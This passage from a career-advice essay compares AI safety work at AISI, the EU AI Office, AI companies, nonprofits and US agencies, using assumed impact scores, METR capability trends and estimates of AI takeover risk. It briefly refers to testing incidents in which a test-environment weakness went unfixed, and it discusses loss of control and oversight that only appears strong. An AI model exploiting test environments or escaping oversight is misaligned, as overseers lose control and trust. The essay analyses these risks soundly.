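People who keep doing research at AISI seem unlikely to lose their technical skills, since members of its Alignment Team were able to help found a highly technical organisation. The risk is greater for people who become advisers. At first, roughly 80% of Irving's technical advice was on one narrow subject, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). By the end, 80% was broad advice across most of AISI's research teams. Irving enjoyed this and went back to research, but already had a long record at OpenAI and DeepMind. A 26-year-old who spent two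 years mostly in meetings might struggle to get a research job afterwards.

Some skills are hard to learn in either institution. Irving thinks an AI company is the easiest place to do research that involves full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) or full access to the internals of the most advanced models. Someone who wants to train such models later should probably learn to do it there.

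The danger may be greater at the AI Office, whose technology specialists also read company documents and advise lawyers. Nobody has published evidence either way. Applicants could ask how much time the team's engineers spent running experiments last month.

### Starting early in a career, or late

Irving recommends the AI Security Institute (AISI) to people both early and late in their careers. For those starting out, Irving says there are few better places to combine a public mission with advanced safety research and get excellent mentoring. AISI tells applicants that talented people will "own important problems early", and it offers five learning days a year and money for conferences.

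But mentors leave. AISI's careers page now lists Irving and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who was a research director, as former staff, and several members of the Alignment Team have left since Irving did. Junior applicants should find out who would supervise them and how long that person expects to stay.

Beginners may not find the same training at Resolution, the new nonprofit. It does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and admits that competing for experienced researchers could reduce opportunities for beginners. If other nonprofits do the same, AISI will become more valuable as a place to learn, provided it keeps enough experienced people to teach.

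Senior entrants gain less skill, mainly learning how ministers and officials reach decisions, but they take less risk because they already have a reputation. Irving also found the work a personal relief. Safety research at a company can speed up AI development as well as make it safer, and Irving found this uncomfortable day to day, despite thinking such research was often justified. Junior administrators at the AI Office may gain the least, because much of what they learn is specific to the Commission and their first contracts last only a year.

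### Do people who join early end up in charge?

It takes years to earn trust and learn how an institution works. Some argue that people who care about catastrophic risks should therefore join well before the most important decisions, or others will hold the senior posts by then. *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024), published on artificialintelligenceact.eu when the office was new, said there would be "ample opportunities" to take on leadership roles.

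Early recruits to the AI Office have had mixed success in reaching senior jobs. Grosse-Holz leads work on AI safety there, but the top job in the safety unit went to Matthieu Delescluse, a digital policy veteran, and the lead scientific adviser came from Oxford. When Delescluse got the job, MLex reported that a recent departure would lead to further changes in the office's leadership. Other senior jobs may therefore open up, though not necessarily for people who joined early.

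AISI's early staff, such as Leung and Ilott, have risen further. But when Ilott was promoted, the director's job went to Adam Beaumont from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was director, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026). AISI had three directors in about a year, so it is hard to plan a career around becoming director at the right moment.

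The argument for joining early is strongest for people who aren't yet well known. If, to use invented numbers, half of those who join now are still in government in four years, and a fifth of those have senior posts, then someone who joins now has a 10% chance of holding a senior post by then. An unknown researcher who stays outside might have only a 1% chance of being recruited directly into one, so joining now would make them ten times as likely to hold one. A famous professor might have a 10% chance either way.

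The chance to join AISI early is also passing, since it already has hundreds of staff. The AI Office has just begun to enforce the law, so people who join in 2027 could still help decide how it runs investigations. But their contracts may end before the decision they were waiting for is made. People with short AI timelines should look for a post that already has the influence they want.

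## Would the same person achieve more at an AI company or a nonprofit?

A senior machine learning researcher may well achieve more in a European government than at an AI company, mainly because governments attract fewer people of similar ability. The advantage is small, though, and would disappear if the next-best candidate were strong or the commissioner were timid. An early-career policy generalist will often do better to start at a nonprofit.

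The answer depends on how much of the newest models each employer's staff can see, whose decisions they can influence, how freely they can choose and publish their work, and how good the person hired instead would be.

### The case for an AI company

A company's safety researchers can study a model while it is still in training and look at its internals. That access matters most for loss of control. The summer's incidents happened during testing, when the AI Act may not apply. A researcher at OpenAI who had noticed the weakness in the test environment might have got it fixed in time, while an official in Brussels or London would not have had the chance.

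Security is another job that insiders have to do, because an official can order a company to protect its models but the company's engineers have to carry out the order. Paul Christiano, who used to head safety at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. They had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano thinks better security would take months to build, possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

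Companies can also act without waiting for a law. Christiano (2026) argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that a developer can do a lot alone, such as strengthening its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about the risks. Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. Very few people will ever sit on the committee, and most of a company's safety staff have to persuade somebody who does.

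### How weak is influence from inside?

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month also suggests that company leaders are hard to persuade. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns most of what it knows, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In the resignation posts, which reached 100 million people according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Hopkins, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, 2026).

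Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend). According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. If he thinks the company lacks a plan, a new recruit is unlikely to supply one.

But Coxon and Hubinger were talking about how fast to build more capable systems, the largest decision a company faces. Safety staff probably have much more say over smaller decisions, such as how to monitor an AI agent.

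Staff may also have more influence together than any of them has alone. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but admits that few people share his view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms for now. By this reasoning, a researcher who wants to change a company's strategy should spend time persuading colleagues. That is slow, and it would be very hard to tell whether it had worked.

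Hubinger's reply shows that company staff can sometimes criticise their employer in public, which few civil servants could do. Civil servants also have less choice over what to study and which details to publish.

Most of them are also fairly easy to replace. The companies pay well enough to choose among many strong applicants, so q is high. The exceptions are people with an unusual skill, or people who would raise a concern that the runner-up would keep quiet about.

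Policy jobs at companies suit fewer safety-minded people. A policy team may help write documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and it influences what the company tells legislators. But its members work for executives whose business AI laws would restrict, so a generalist who wants stricter rules might spend years arguing for weaker ones.

### What a nonprofit can do without authority

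According to *Reflections on AISI*, Irving no longer thinks that most useful safety research belongs inside companies, because company teams work on a fairly narrow range of strategies. They naturally choose research that needs their special access, and then come to see that research as the most important. Nobody knows whether those strategies will be enough, and Irving doesn't expect any single approach to alignment to work, so there is reason for outside groups to try others. Irving was about to start a nonprofit when writing this and so wasn't neutral, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

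Nonprofits have usually had worse access to models than companies or AISI, but that is changing for a few of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

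The first big result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. The AI Office has the legal power to demand access as deep as METR's, and a company can't cancel that access. But METR published its assessment while the AI Office was still waiting for answers to written questions.

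Ministers and companies don't have to listen to nonprofits, but some nonprofits' ideas have become policy. In 2023 METR was promoting the idea that companies should state in advance which dangerous abilities would require better safeguards or a halt. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, which Britain co-hosted, companies promised to do something very similar. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast about the Brussels effect, was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice. While the experts were writing the Code, he probably had more say over frontier companies' duties than most Commission officials did.

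These successes depended on an official who wanted the advice. Pour Demain can recommend more staff for the AI Office, but the Commission and the EU's budget negotiators decide how many it gets.

Nonprofit staff have the most freedom to choose their subject and argue in public. But they need donors, and AI safety has few large ones, so researchers may struggle to pursue ideas those donors dislike. Nonprofit staff also vary more in how replaceable they are than staff at the other employers. For a founder whose organisation would not otherwise exist, q may be close to zero, while it is probably high for a junior research post at a well-known institute.

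### Washington, for people who can work there

80,000 Hours says that decision makers in Washington often defer to agency experts and congressional staff, so even fairly junior people there can make a big difference. It also thinks carrying out a policy well is often harder than finding a good idea, which favours people inside government.

The White House's interruption of AISI's testing supports 80,000 Hours' view that Washington has a lot of power. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. V in the formula was very large for any official who could influence the interruption or the accord. American officials can also test models before release, through CAISI.

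US agencies have fewer rules to enforce than the AI Office because Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Many of the jobs are also partisan. 80,000 Hours warns that a past donation to one party can shut a person out of many posts, and political appointees leave when the presidency changes hands. An American machine learning engineer's chances of being hired might therefore depend on which party is in power.

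People without US citizenship have few federal options, though some jobs in Congress are open to permanent residents. State governments are another possibility. 80,000 Hours describes their jobs as less competitive and their lawmaking as faster, but Congress could override state laws. A European without US citizenship or permanent residency can still join a nonprofit think tank in Washington.

### The case for Brussels and London

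The best reason to prefer a European government is that it is short of the kind of people companies already have. In 2024 Irving thought every kind of safety work was short of staff, but technical work close to policy was even shorter, especially of senior researchers. Irving asked many people whether to join AISI or stay in a company safety team, and all but one recommended AISI. They were presumably people Irving knew and trusted, so this was not a random sample. Irving also thought it would be bad if every technical researcher moved into policy.

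AISI's shortage has since eased, but the AI Office is still short of specialists and can't recruit outside the EU. An EU citizen who has trained or tested frontier models may therefore face much weaker competition in Brussels than in London or San Francisco.

That person would also have stronger legal powers over frontier companies than at any other employer compared here. AISI depends on goodwill, but Irving says its researchers have plenty of access to very senior decision makers.

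European officials have the least freedom to choose and publish their work. Their superiors can also ignore them, as company executives can.

### Two people and four jobs

Suppose two people both hold German and American citizenship, so all four options are open to them. One is a senior machine learning researcher who has tested frontier models. The other is a policy generalist two years out of university.

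All the numbers below are assumptions. V, career capital (C) and expected harm (H) are measured in points, and 100 points is the value of every frontier company in the world getting one important kind of decision right, such as how to contain a model during testing. V is 80 for the AI Office because some models never reach the European market. It is 30 for a single company and 40 for a nonprofit, whose idea could spread to everyone but which nobody has to adopt.

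| Researcher's job | V | p | q | C | H | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 80 | 5% | 1% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| AI company | 30 | 20% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Nonprofit | 40 | 9% | 3% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| US government | 100 | 3% | 1% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

For the AI Office, 80 × (5% − 1%) is 3.2. Adding 0.3 for career capital and subtracting 0.5 for harm gives 3.0. The researcher is four times as likely to change a decision at the company as at the AI Office, but the company would have hired somebody nearly as good.

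The AI Office comes first, but any of these changes would reverse that:

- If the runner-up in Brussels is better than expected and q is 2%, the AI Office falls to 2.2 and the nonprofit wins.
- If commissioners drop half the well-founded cases for political reasons, p and q both halve, and the AI Office comes last with 1.4.
- If the researcher has a rare skill and q at the company is only 8%, the company wins with 3.2.
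- If the researcher knows the right people in Washington and p there is 5%, the US government wins with 3.8.

Nobody can estimate p or q to within a percentage point, so the researcher shouldn't treat the order in the table as a conclusion. The list of facts that would change that order is more useful. For example, the researcher can ask who else has applied, or what happened to the last finding the team sent to its superiors.

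The generalist has much less influence everywhere.

| Generalist's job | V | p | q | C | H | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ministry or parliament | 80 | 1% | 0.75% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| AI company's policy team | 30 | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Nonprofit | 40 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| US government | 100 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The nonprofit ranks higher here because it is small enough for a beginner to write something officials will read. Career capital makes up most of each total, so the main question for the generalist is which job would teach them the most.

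The European job would come out far ahead if the generalist joined the small team that is deciding what counts as a serious AI incident. In that case, p might be 2% instead of 1%, which would raise the total to 1.3. This is what the Commission staff meant when they wrote that the unit matters more than the grade. But someone who applies through a general competition can't count on being placed in that team.

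### Is there enough time?

These totals leave out how long each job takes to produce results. A person who applied for the AI Office's 2027 posts before the September deadline might start in July 2027. If they need nine months to learn the job, they would start to influence decisions in spring 2028. The Commission took about two years from opening proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act to issuing its first fine, in December 2025. A case of that length opened in spring 2028 would end in spring 2030.

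AI could be very different by then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of models' time horizons. A time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow about sevenfold in the ten months between the application and the first day at work, and about a hundredfold during a two-year case.

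METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities have been advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

Christiano has become more worried as this evidence has accumulated. In September he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and stressed that these were subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. In November he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by calling an AI takeover a high risk within three years. About a week later he said the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than 1%, and put the chance of superintelligence within that year at perhaps one in three unless the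 industry slowed down. The three-year period he described in the lecture ends in November 2029, several months before the imagined case would end.

Others read the same data more cautiously. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than before, but thinks runaway acceleration afterwards is "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power might still hold it back. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times those AI actually handled at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

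The trend looks more solid than the exact figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what to test is a large part of the work at both AISI and the AI Office. People who are good at this are hard to replace for now, either with another person or with a machine, while those who mainly code other people's tests are becoming easier to replace.

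Short timelines can change the ranking. Suppose companies and governments will make every decision that matters within the next 24 months, so career capital is worthless. The AI Office takes nine months to hire the researcher, who takes another three to become useful, which uses up half the period. At the company or the nonprofit, hiring and becoming useful take six months in total. The AI Office's score falls to 1.35, the company's to about 1.1 and the nonprofit's to 1.65, which puts the nonprofit first. Someone already working effectively at the AI Office would lose no time and would score 2.7 by staying.

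The usual reply to the timing objection is that technical staff can have an effect before a case ends. AISI's quick test of Mythos and Irving's early work on the Seoul Commitments are examples, and the AI Office sent its first formal questions about three weeks after its powers took effect. A company that receives a well-aimed question may fix the problem before answering, because fixing it is cheaper than defending it. Someone doing this kind of work could realistically be useful in their first year.

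The reply is right about people who already have the skills and can start soon, but it doesn't apply to a graduate who hopes to become a head of unit, or to a lawyer whose work has an effect only when a court confirms a decision.

Short timelines also make some government work more valuable. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would need national and international coordination, which companies can't provide alone. If that is right, an official who helps to negotiate common rules at the G20 in 2027 might matter more under short timelines than long ones. Even on Christiano's September figures, there is an 85% chance of getting through three years without losing control, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every job that takes until 2030 to have an effect.

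### How each job can do harm

80,000 Hours thinks US government work is more likely to cause accidental harm than most other jobs in AI policy. Governments are powerful, and a bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report, in Europe as well as in the US.

Officials risk turning AI safety into one side's cause. The sides are the two parties in Washington and may be Europe and the United States in Brussels. An official who defends a safety case by appealing to Europe's independence from American technology could give American politicians a reason to dismiss the evidence. Warnings can also backfire, since a minister who hears how powerful AI might become may decide to build it faster.

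Rules can also target the wrong problem. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, mostly about prescription drugs, but deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegal fentanyl had become the main cause. A rule on frontier AI could go out of date much faster. If the Code of Practice required a test that every new model passed, companies would keep running it and the AI Office would keep filing the results, even though the test missed the real danger. Overcautious rules also do harm, for instance by keeping a model that finds security flaws away from the hospitals that need it.

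People outside government can do harm by making weak oversight look strong. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, and quotes its statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. On this view, an excellent researcher who joins METR makes the problem worse, because their reputation makes the weak oversight more convincing.

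Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. The heavy redactions support part of the criticism. But METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least knew how much they couldn't see. An outside evaluator who can't secure the same right should probably turn the work down.

AISI runs a similar risk when it tests models it has no power to stop. The AI Office will too if companies can cite a closed file as proof that a model is safe. An official can reduce the risk by writing down what the office did not check.

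Even good safety research at a company can do harm, because it can also speed up AI development. Well-known safety researchers also make a company more attractive to customers and recruits, so H is highest for the company in both tables. A researcher who doubts that safety work speeds up AI much could reasonably cut the company's H from 0.9 to 0.3, which would raise its total to 2.6, equal to the nonprofit's.
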